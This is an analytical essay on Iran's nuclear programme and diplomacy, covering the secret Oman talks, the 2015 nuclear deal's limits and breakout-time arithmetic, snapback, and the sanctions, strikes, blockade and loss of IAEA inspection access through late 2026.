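The 2011 centrifuge count comes from the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), and the 2013 count from *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a Harvard briefing book on the deal. The 2012 figure is the 2011 count plus the roughly 5,000 machines that Iran installed over the following year, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*.

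The Critical Threats Project (2013) concluded that sanctions had not curbed Iran's ability to produce centrifuges. That is right, but the number of machines enriching uranium stayed at about 10,000 from early 2012, so the installed total exaggerates the growth in output. Iran may have left the other installed machines idle to avoid provoking an attack, to have something to trade, or because they did not work well. It could still have switched on idle machines if it had rushed to build a bomb.

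Sabotage had done more direct damage than sanctions. The Stuxnet computer virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably cut the number of centrifuges enriching at Natanz from 5,000 to under 4,000 around the end of 2009. Iran had more than made up the loss by 2011.

### The channel through Oman

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2011, according to the Associated Press. Informed Comment (2015) reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister in 2011, gave an Iranian newspaper a similar account. William Burns, the American deputy secretary of state, led more serious talks from early 2013. Al-Monitor's *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013) says that the talks gained momentum in August, when President Obama exchanged letters with Iran's new president, Hassan Rouhani.

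According to a book excerpt published by ThePrint, the channel convinced Rouhani before his election that Washington was serious. But Salehi recalled that Rouhani learned of the talks after taking office and could hardly believe it. Either way, the talks had started under Rouhani's hardline predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, so the election of a more moderate president does not explain why Iran was willing to talk.

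During these contacts the United States came to accept that Iran would keep some enrichment. According to the excerpt in ThePrint, Washington had run out of alternatives. Obama thought an attack would let Iran justify building a bomb, and the other negotiating powers already favoured allowing limited enrichment. Burns (2015) wrote that the United States could not "wish or bomb away" Iran's knowledge of how to enrich, but could tightly limit and monitor what Iran did with it.

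An interim deal followed on 24 November 2013. Under its text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, a final agreement would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme". Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent, diluted or converted its stock of that material, and stopped installing centrifuges. In exchange it got about $7 billion in sanctions relief, according to the estimate in MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). The main oil and banking sanctions stayed, so Iran still had a strong reason to seek a final deal.

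Even this simple deal led to a dispute over compliance. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that none of the agency's reports showed Iran's stock of low-enriched gas below the required level, which he put at 7.5 tons. Brookings gives the cap as 7,650 kg and says Iran exceeded it at times but got back under it by each deadline. A cap that applies only on certain dates is easier to meet, but it lets the stock grow between those dates.

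### What brought Iran to agree

The case for sanctions begins with Iran's dependence on oil, which provided 50 to 60 per cent of government revenue. Rouhani campaigned on ending the country's isolation and took office in August 2013. Iran accepted limits within four months, after seven years of refusing the UN's demand for a suspension.

Critics of this explanation point out that the secret contacts in Oman started before the oil sanctions, and that Iran had offered in 2005 to limit enrichment. They argue that it was the American position that changed in 2013. But the 2005 offer was for a first stage on the way to a much larger plant, and Iran accepted far stricter terms in 2015. The secret contacts also produced no limits until the sanctions had cut oil revenue by about half.

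The two explanations are compatible, as the compliance inequality shows. Suppose Iran would lose 10 by giving up enrichment completely, but only 5 if it could keep a small programme. If sanctions impose a loss of 8 and complying brings a 0.8 chance of relief, the expected gain from complying is 6.4, so Iran accepts the smaller demand and refuses the larger. If sanctions impose a loss of only 4, the expected gain is 3.2, and Iran refuses both. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this neither the sanctions nor the American concession would have been enough alone.

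Richard Nephew, the lead sanctions expert on the American negotiating team, takes a similar view in his book *The Art of Sanctions*. He describes sanctions as a contest between pain and the target's resolve, and says the target must also see an acceptable way out. The sanctions scholar George Lopez, whose work Davenport reviews, is more sceptical of broad sanctions on banking and trade, which he says usually make the target more defiant. He also finds that when sanctions do change a state's behaviour, they usually do so within two and a half years. Iran first became more defiant, adding centrifuges, and then signed the interim deal less than two years after the oil sanctions began.

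The concession on enrichment probably made a deal possible, and sanctions probably explain why Iran accepted such strict terms. But holding out for zero enrichment gave Iran time to expand its programme. In 2005 it had only a small pilot plant, and by the time Washington dropped the demand it had about 19,500 centrifuges.

### The limits and the inspections

Iran agreed the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal allowed Iran to run 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz and required it to store the surplus machines there under IAEA monitoring. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent in other forms.

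Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain and hard to bomb. The nuclear deal let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges there but no uranium, and Iran was to use some of them to make isotopes for medicine and industry. At Arak, Iran was building a reactor that could have produced one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year. The deal required Iran to fill the reactor's core vessel with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. At the end of each operating cycle of about 250 days, the new reactor would hold roughly 1 kg of plutonium, about an eighth of a significant quantity. Iran would also send all the spent fuel abroad.

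Under the nuclear deal, inspectors could monitor all the uranium ore concentrate Iran produced, count the rotors and bellows used in centrifuges, and visit Natanz and Fordow daily. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed its own hidden supply of uranium and centrifuges. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to buy sensitive equipment only through a channel the other parties supervised.

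If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it would ask Iran for an explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, a joint commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany had one vote each, so they could overrule Iran, Russia and China.

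Critics objected that 24 days would be enough to clean up a site, and the 24 days did not include the time Iran took over its first explanation. NIAC's *The Deal Cuts Off Iran's Pathways to a Nuclear Weapon*, from an Iranian-American advocacy group, replies that traces of nuclear material at an enrichment plant would last for months or years. This is a good answer for plants that handle uranium, although Iraq replaced a whole laboratory at Rashdiya, which shows how far a government may go to clean up a site. The reply is less convincing for computer modelling or tests of conventional explosives, which might leave no uranium behind.

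### Calculating the breakout time

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The Washington Institute calculates that making one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 170 SWU if the leftover uranium still contains 0.4 per cent uranium-235. A significant quantity, about 28 kg at that enrichment, therefore takes about 4,700 SWU, which Heinonen rounds to 5,000.

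An IR-1 delivered about 0.9 SWU a year in practice, according to the Critical Threats Project (2012). The 5,060 machines at Natanz would therefore provide:

**5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year**

**5,000 ÷ 4,554 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months**

Starting with low-enriched uranium shortens the time needed because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Producing a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from 3.67 per cent feed takes only about 63 SWU, so a bomb's worth takes about 1,760. With plenty of this feed, the same centrifuges would finish in four to five months.

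One bomb would take about 1,100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas as feed, but the deal allowed Iran 300 kg, enough for about a quarter of a bomb. Using that 300 kg would save roughly 800 separative work units (SWU). Iran would then need about 4,200 SWU, and the breakout time would be 11 months.

| Case | Capacity, SWU a year | Work needed, SWU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013, all 18,472 IR-1s, with plenty of low-enriched gas | 16,600 | 1,760 | 5–6 weeks |
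| Deal, natural uranium only | 4,550 | 5,000 | 13 months |
| Deal, with the permitted 300 kg | 4,550 | 4,200 | 11 months |
| Deal's centrifuges, but no limit on the stock | 4,550 | 1,760 | 4–5 months |

The cap on the stockpile therefore did as much as the cut in centrifuges to lengthen breakout time. The American government's estimate of about a year is close to these results, but it also assumed that Iran would leave its surplus machines in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* criticises this assumption as it applies to the roughly 1,000 second-generation IR-2m machines. At Heinonen's figure of 5 SWU each, they could have added 5,000 SWU a year and, once running, cut breakout time to between five and six months.

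Brookings answers a similar criticism about the stored IR-1s by noting that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 centrifuges in a year, and that inspectors would notice if it began moving machines out of storage. This is less reassuring for the IR-2ms, because Iran would need to reinstall only 1,000 of them. The one-year figure is better read as a rough target than a guarantee.

Iran was unlikely to race for a bomb at sites under inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that American intelligence agencies thought it would more probably use secret plants. The calculation does not cover that route, and monitoring ore and centrifuge parts did more to guard against it than the limits at Natanz did.

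### A veto turned round

The United States wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions quickly if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto a new resolution. The negotiators therefore changed the question that the Security Council would vote on. Under the Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, even because of a single veto, the old sanctions returned automatically, and no country could block their return alone.

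The complaining state was supposed to take the dispute first to the joint commission, and then to foreign ministers or an advisory board. Unless the parties agreed to extend them, these steps would take up to 35 days, bringing the total to 65 days. Heinonen estimated that inspectors might need three months to confirm a concealed breach, since laboratories would have to analyse two rounds of samples. Confirming the breach and completing the dispute process would therefore take about five months, leaving other governments roughly half a year in an 11-month breakout.

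Snapback addressed the hawkish objection that relief is hard to reverse, but it somewhat weakened Iran's confidence that relief would last. No court or inspector had to confirm the accusation, and the advisory board's opinion was not binding. The resolution protected existing contracts only if they were consistent with the deal and the restored sanctions. A company considering a ten-year investment in Iran had to allow for one government ending it.

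Snapback was also a poor response to small breaches. Iran had said it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a government that used snapback over a minor violation might lose the whole deal. Britain, France and Germany did not use it until August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire.

Iran had no equivalent remedy if the United States broke its promises. It could complain to the commission, but its only real way to retaliate was to resume nuclear work, a threat that was believable because it still had centrifuges in storage.

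### Expiry dates, missiles and past work

Many of the limits were temporary.

| Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years |
| Snapback | 10 years from October 2015 |
| 3.67 per cent enrichment, 300 kg stock, no uranium at Fordow, no reprocessing | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
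| Additional Protocol; ban on work to design a nuclear explosive | No end date |

After ten years Iran could start replacing its old centrifuges with models three to five times as powerful. Installing 3,000 machines four times as powerful as an IR-1 would give it 10,800 SWU a year and cut its breakout time to less than five months, even with the 300 kg cap. *3. Uranium* records disagreement about the breakout time in year 15, with some contributors expecting two to three months and others a few weeks.

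Defenders of the deal argue that without it, Iran could have reached a breakout time of weeks or days much sooner, and that much of the monitoring would continue after the limits expired. The first argument is persuasive, since fifteen years of limits are better than none if Iran's programme would otherwise have kept growing. The monitoring argument is weaker, because once breakout took only a few weeks, even prompt detection would leave little time to respond. The deal gave time for a longer agreement or a change in Iran's aims, but did not guarantee either.

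Missiles were a separate complaint. The 2010 UN resolution had forbidden Iran to work on missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads. Resolution 2231 only "called upon" Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to carry them, for up to eight years, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. Iran soon tested missiles and denied designing them for nuclear weapons.

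Defenders of the deal reply that a missile is far less dangerous without a nuclear warhead. Iran relied on missiles to deter its neighbours because its air force was old, and it would have demanded much more in return for giving them up. But because the deal didn't cover missiles, the United States could keep its missile sanctions, along with others over terrorism and human rights. These sanctions discouraged foreign banks from returning to Iran and reduced the benefit it got for its nuclear concessions.

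The critics had a stronger case about Iran's past weapons work. The deal required Iran to answer the IAEA's questions by October 2015, but the Belfer Center noted that the specific steps were not public. In December the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The IAEA's board closed the inquiry, although Iran had never admitted to a weapons programme.

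A full account of Iran's past weapons work would have helped inspectors know which people and workshops to watch. But demanding a confession would have put Iran in Iraq's position in 1995, when admitting old lies increased suspicion. The negotiators chose to secure limits on current work instead. In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of weapons documents from a Tehran warehouse, which confirmed that Iran had kept records it had not shown the IAEA. The documents mainly concerned work from before 2004, so they were evidence of concealment rather than of a new breach of the enrichment limits.

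### What the inspectors confirmed

Iran had to act before it got most of the sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, and on 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the required steps. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted the agreed sanctions that day.

Over the next two years the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, kept its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kg, ran no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz and enriched nothing at Fordow. The deal set Iran's estimated needs for heavy water, a liquid used in reactors like Arak's, at 130 tonnes. Iran's stock exceeded this figure twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and both times Iran sent heavy water abroad to get back below it.

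The agency was more cautious about what Iran might be hiding. It had not yet reached the broader conclusion that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, said in 2017 that it had limited means of checking the ban on weapons design work. Inspectors could verify the centrifuges and uranium Iran had declared. They had found no secret plant but could not yet rule one out. Amano was still reporting that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

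## Iran since 2018: maximum pressure, war and the loss of inspection

When the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, inspectors could enter Iran's enrichment plants every day. By November 2026 Iran let them into only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power station, and the IAEA did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. In between, the United States relied first on sanctions, then on bombing alongside Israel, and in 2026 on a naval blockade combined with an offer of sanctions relief.

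### Sanctions alone, 2018 to 2025

President Trump restored American sanctions in stages between August and November 2018. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had listed twelve demands in May. Iran would have to stop enriching uranium, give a full account of its past weapons work and let inspectors into any site in the country. The other nine covered missiles, detained foreigners, Iran's armed allies and its conduct across the region. In return, Pompeo offered to lift the sanctions and restore diplomatic relations.

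Maximum pressure hurt Iran's economy, which shrank for two years. Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in the spring of 2018, but less than half a million after Washington ended the last exemptions for buyers in May 2019. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but their companies feared American secondary sanctions. A special European payments channel completed only one transaction, for medical goods.

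Pompeo's demands gave Iran little reason to make a nuclear concession, because even ending enrichment would have left most of them unmet. Iran had also just lost the relief it had earned by complying with the 2015 deal. In the compliance inequality, c was high, but r, the chance that complying would bring lasting relief, was close to zero.

Iran at first complied with its commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, while it waited for Europe to make up the lost trade. In May 2019 it announced that it would drop some of the limits, and go further every 60 days, unless it could sell its oil. It exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level that July and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. Iran announced these steps in advance, inspectors watched them, and it could have reversed them within months. That looks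 more like bargaining than a rush for a bomb. Hawks can answer that the deal had left Iran the means to bargain this way.

Iran took two larger steps after violent attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Within a week parliament rushed through a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent and less access for inspectors unless sanctions ended. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. Most analysts attribute both attacks to Israel. Sanctions were part of Iran's motive, since the law sought their removal, but the sabotage also helps explain the enrichment to 60 per cent.

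The table gives the stock in kilograms of uranium, from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The 2015 deal's cap of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas is equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium. Punja explains in *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns* that the stock dipped in 2021 because Iran was using its least enriched uranium to make more highly enriched material.

| Date | Total stock, kg | Highest enrichment | What inspectors could see |
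|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 124 | 3.67% | Enrichment plants daily, centrifuge workshops, other sites under the Additional Protocol |
| May 2019 | 174 | 3.67% | As above |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 4.5% | As above |
| September 2021 | 2,441 | 60% (10 kg) | Declared plants; no Additional Protocol since February |
| November 2022 | 3,674 | 60% (62 kg) | Declared plants; Iran had removed 27 cameras in June |
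| November 2024 | 6,604 | 60% (182 kg) | Declared plants, including Natanz and Fordow |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 60% (441 kg) | Inspections stopped that day |
| November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Many undamaged sites; no bombed ones |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Bushehr only |

When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, inspectors could still measure the uranium at Natanz and Fordow, but they lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. As a result, the IAEA cannot give Iran's current inventory of centrifuges, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran has now had more than five years to make uncounted centrifuges for a secret plant.

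President Biden offered to return to the 2015 deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Engagement preserved a little monitoring. In September 2021, Western governments dropped a plan to rebuke Iran after it agreed to prolong some of the IAEA's surveillance, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Negotiators had almost finished a text by March 2022, but the talks failed that autumn. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give. It also wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

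By 2024 Iran was again exporting around 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, mostly to Chinese refiners that had little business in the United States to lose. The sanctions were therefore doing less damage to Iran's economy by the time it had more nuclear capability to trade. In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA's board censured it anyway, and Iran sharply increased production, more than doubling the stock in the next seven months. The offer came days before the vote and was probably an attempt to avoid it, as hawks can fairly say, but the board would have given up little by accepting it to see whether Iran complied.

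Iran's total uranium stock grew about eightyfold over the seven years. Maximum pressure failed to limit the programme, but inspectors were still weighing the uranium until June 2025.

### Bombing during negotiations

Trump revived maximum pressure in February 2025, and in March he wrote to Ali Khamenei proposing talks with a 60-day deadline. The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks, mediated by Oman, starting on 12 April. They disagreed mainly about whether Iran could keep enriching uranium at all, which had also blocked a deal before 2013.

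On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The next round of talks had been due two days later. American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June.

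Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials say that enrichment has stopped as a result. Sanctions had never stopped enrichment. But The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the uranium had been stored largely in tunnels at Isfahan that seem to have survived, and that the IAEA and Western governments believe much of it is intact.

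The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. In September Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Over the following months inspectors reached every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant at Karun, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. They did not get into any of the bombed facilities.

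### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025 because their power to do so would expire in October. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They judged the Cairo agreement insufficient. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

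The procedure worked as designed, since neither Russia nor China could block it, but both then refused to recognise the result. China was buying most of Iran's oil, so the restored sanctions added less economic pressure than they would have in 2012. The Europeans had also used their strongest threat. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* that neither Washington nor Tehran seemed willing afterwards to take the first step towards talks.

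Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, then formally ended it on 20 November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution. It is hard to say how much access inspectors lost as a result, because Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement by 12 November, according to an IAEA report described in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Doves can argue that snapback removed Iran's reason to implement it, while hawks can argue that Iran never intended to do so.

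### A second war during talks

The United States and Iran resumed indirect talks in February 2026. Grossi attended the Geneva sessions on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Trump had probably chosen war by the time the last Geneva session ended. It adds that the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March, did not indicate that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

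Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. The new strikes hit some nuclear sites, but the IAEA already had no access to the most important ones, so its findings in June differed little from those of February. The agency did lose access to the undamaged sites it had been visiting since the previous summer, and it has inspected only Bushehr since the war began.

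Attacks during negotiations also affect what Iran can expect from future talks. An Iranian official who recommended concessions in either year would have to explain why those concessions would have prevented the attack. Hawks reply that Trump had set a deadline in 2025 and that Israel attacked two days after it ran out, so the threat was credible and Iran had ignored it. This is a good argument about the threat, but it does little to show Iran that it would be safe if it complied, which is the other half of Pauly's assurance dilemma.

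### A blockade with an offer attached

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, and American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad. When they failed to agree, the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. A blockade causes economic loss, as sanctions do, but it is a form of military force because warships enforce it and international law treats it as an act of war. Unlike sanctions, it does not depend on foreign banks and buyers choosing to obey.

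Both governments could now bargain with something unrelated to uranium, Iran with the strait and the United States with its blockade. In late April Iran proposed reopening the strait and ending the war first and leaving nuclear talks for later, according to Axios' *Iran offers U.S. deal to reopen strait but postpone nuclear talks* (2026). Washington feared it would lose leverage if it lifted the blockade first. In May Iran reportedly offered to dilute part of its highly enriched uranium and send the rest to a third country (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Trump wanted all of it removed.

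On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum, usually called the Islamabad Memorandum. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Both countries declared the war over. Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons, and the two agreed to settle the future of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. They gave themselves 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final deal. The United States committed to ending all US and UN sanctions. The US Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August.

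Members of both American parties objected that Iran would be paid at once for vague nuclear promises. The objection is partly right, since Iran could sell oil immediately but did not have to dilute any uranium before a final deal. But the licence was temporary, and the United States had twice bombed Iran during talks, so Iran was unlikely to move first without some payment.

Where the diluted uranium would end up also mattered. Mixing 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium with natural uranium to dilute it to 3.67 per cent would produce nearly nine tonnes, more than forty times what the 2015 deal let Iran keep. Iran would need far longer to make a bomb from that than from the 60 per cent uranium, but it would still own the material. According to Davenport, Trump appeared to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. The two sides were closer on enrichment. Trump suggested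 he would accept a 15-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, and Iran was open to a shorter suspension.

### Whether Iran had promised to admit inspectors

Within days, the two governments disagreed about access. After talks in Switzerland on 21–22 June, Vice President JD Vance said the United States, Iran and the IAEA would discuss inspections that week. Grossi said inspections would take place and that only dates and procedures remained. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites or the nuclear material, and that a final agreement would settle the question.

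The memorandum fits Gharibabadi's reading better. According to the IAEA's summary, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), supervised dilution would require inspectors at the stockpile, but only as part of the final agreement. Iran's older safeguards agreement, however, obliges it to admit inspectors whether or not it has a deal with Washington, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend that agreement. The American negotiators could have asked for one early visit to the Isfahan tunnels in exchange for the oil licence. Without such a step, Iran received the first benefit while the IAEA gained no information.

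The truce began to fail before anyone could test the nuclear terms. The United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. Eleven days later Gharibabadi said that the United States had stopped carrying out its side and that Iran was responding in kind. Gulf News' *Trump's 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on* reports that the blockade and the oil sanctions were back by mid-August, before the licence was due to expire. The National's *Deadline for US-Iran agreement expires with stalemate set to continue* (2026) reports that Tehran maintained the 60 days had never begun.

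The memorandum is therefore weak evidence against combining pressure with an offer, because it lasted three weeks and broke down over shipping, and the two sides had barely discussed uranium. But it does show a drawback of the war. By closing the strait, Iran had gained a bargaining tool it did not have in 2015, and the nuclear programme became one dispute among several.

On 19 August Trump announced "Economic Warfare" against Iran and threatened any country that did business with it. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, found it unclear what new measures Trump had in mind.

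### The position at the end of 2026

Nobody outside Iran has verified its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since June 2025. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. If Iran can reach its stock, a hidden plant with about 200 of its better centrifuges could enrich enough for one bomb to weapons grade in roughly a month.

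The agency also does not know the location of the Isfahan enrichment plant it was about to visit when the bombing began, or whether the plant contains nuclear material. In its report of 13 November, it said it still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work, though this does not mean it found that Iran had diverted any.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) by FDD, a hawkish research institute in Washington. FDD did not expect China or Russia to support new penalties. In a statement published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Western sponsors argued that more than a year of patience had not improved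 Iran's cooperation. The referral may matter as a record of the breach, but the UN sanctions it might have led to were already in force.

Iran says that it cannot apply normal safeguards while the United States threatens to bomb it again. Its officials argue that inspectors' data could guide new strikes. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In November Gharibabadi made access to the damaged sites conditional on a permanent end to the war and American acceptance of Iran's terms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

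Iran's fear that inspections would help an attacker choose targets is reasonable, since inspectors who verified the hidden uranium would learn where it is. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, and Iran has already been attacked twice. But the fear explains less well why Iran has also closed the Tehran research reactor to inspectors since the war began, because the reactor's location is well known. Iran seems to be withholding access there as a bargaining tool.

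Grossi has suggested reviving the Cairo procedures and letting inspectors return in small steps that take account of Iran's security concerns. Iran replied in a letter of 3 November, citing Trump's continuing threats against its nuclear sites. That autumn the United States had responded to an Iranian proposal to reopen the strait and begin nuclear talks, but Iran called the response inadequate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

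Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. Pezeshkian ruled this out in September 2025, when the UN sanctions returned, but Iran threatened it after the attacks of 2026. The treaty requires three months' notice. Leaving would end the IAEA's visits to Bushehr, and other governments would lose the legal basis for demanding the rest of the inspections. It would also give the United States and Israel a reason to attack again, which may be why Iran has so far only threatened to leave.

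### The case that force worked

Hawks can point out that Iran says it is no longer enriching uranium. Before June 2025 it had three working enrichment plants and was adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Davenport, who opposed the war, also saw no concerted effort to rebuild. Iran's leaders must also pay for recovery from two wars, and the economy was already in crisis before the blockade.

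On this view, losing inspections matters less than it seems. Inspectors watched Iran's stock of enriched uranium grow for years and could not stop it. Spies and satellites can now detect a new plant, and aircraft can destroy it. Israeli intelligence reportedly noticed that Iran may have moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Andrea Stricker, an analyst at FDD, thinks Iran keeps inspectors out because it hopes to recover a weapons capability, and she expects more strikes if it tries (FDD, 2025).

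Constraining Iran without an agreement is a coherent policy, but it requires the United States and Israel to find every important site and to be willing to strike again for as long as Iran keeps its scientists. It is also expensive. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake* puts the direct military cost of the 2026 war at probably more than $100 billion.

### The case that force made a bomb more likely

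Doves reply that the bombing destroyed the parts of the programme that outsiders understood best. Iran still knows how to build centrifuge halls and can replace them. The most dangerous item, the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, probably survived, and the IAEA knows far less about its location than it did before the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that military attacks cannot eliminate Iran's ability to build a bomb.

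Iran's motive may have changed too. It spent two decades close to a bomb without building one, and its enemies attacked it twice and killed its leader. North Korea, which did build one, has not suffered anything similar. The value of the weapon, v in the inequality, has probably risen for Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father. He permitted the June memorandum but said publicly that he had a different view of what it should contain.

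The doves' argument is weakened by the fact that Iran has had eighteen months to act on this motive and nobody has seen it do so. Satellites watch known sites, and a small enrichment plant could fit in a tunnel, so a secret programme could go unseen. But if no observation could count against such a programme, the doves' argument would be no better than the American argument in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons.

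Hawks have the stronger case on how much uranium Iran can now enrich, and doves on what outsiders can verify. Sanctions led to reduced inspection access in 2021, and war removed most of what remained. For a government that wants Iran to accept a verifiable limit, this loss of access matters more than the change in enrichment capacity, because inspectors would now take a long time to confirm even an honest Iranian declaration.

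### Evidence that would help to decide

An inventory of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent would help most. If inspectors found all of it in the Isfahan tunnels, the fear of a secret rush to a bomb would look exaggerated. If much of it were missing, the strikes would have caused inspectors to lose track of material that the attacks were meant to keep out of a weapon. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg before the attacks and estimated the other 8 kg, so a discrepancy of a few kilograms would prove little. They would also need Iran's centrifuge production records since February 2021 to see whether enough machines were missing to equip a hidden plant.

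Neither count would show why Iran acted as it did. The dates of its decisions would be better evidence. Documents showing that its leaders ordered a bomb before June 2025 would support the hawks, while documents showing that they gave the order after the attacks would support the doves.

The two sides also differ on when Iran should be expected to rebuild. If fear of further strikes restrains Iran, as the hawks argue, it should start rebuilding when the threat recedes. Their opponents argue that the strikes make Iran want a bomb, which implies that it should work hardest when the threat is greatest, and the threat has been high since June 2025. Satellite evidence so far favours the hawks, though eighteen months is a short time to rebuild an underground industry.

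Washington could test sooner whether Iran is withholding access mainly because it fears attack. It might, for example, promise not to strike for six months and permit oil sales for the same period, in return for a single IAEA visit to the Isfahan tunnels. A government that mainly feared attack should find that offer tempting. If Iran still refused after the promise had held for several months, fear would no longer be enough to explain the refusal.

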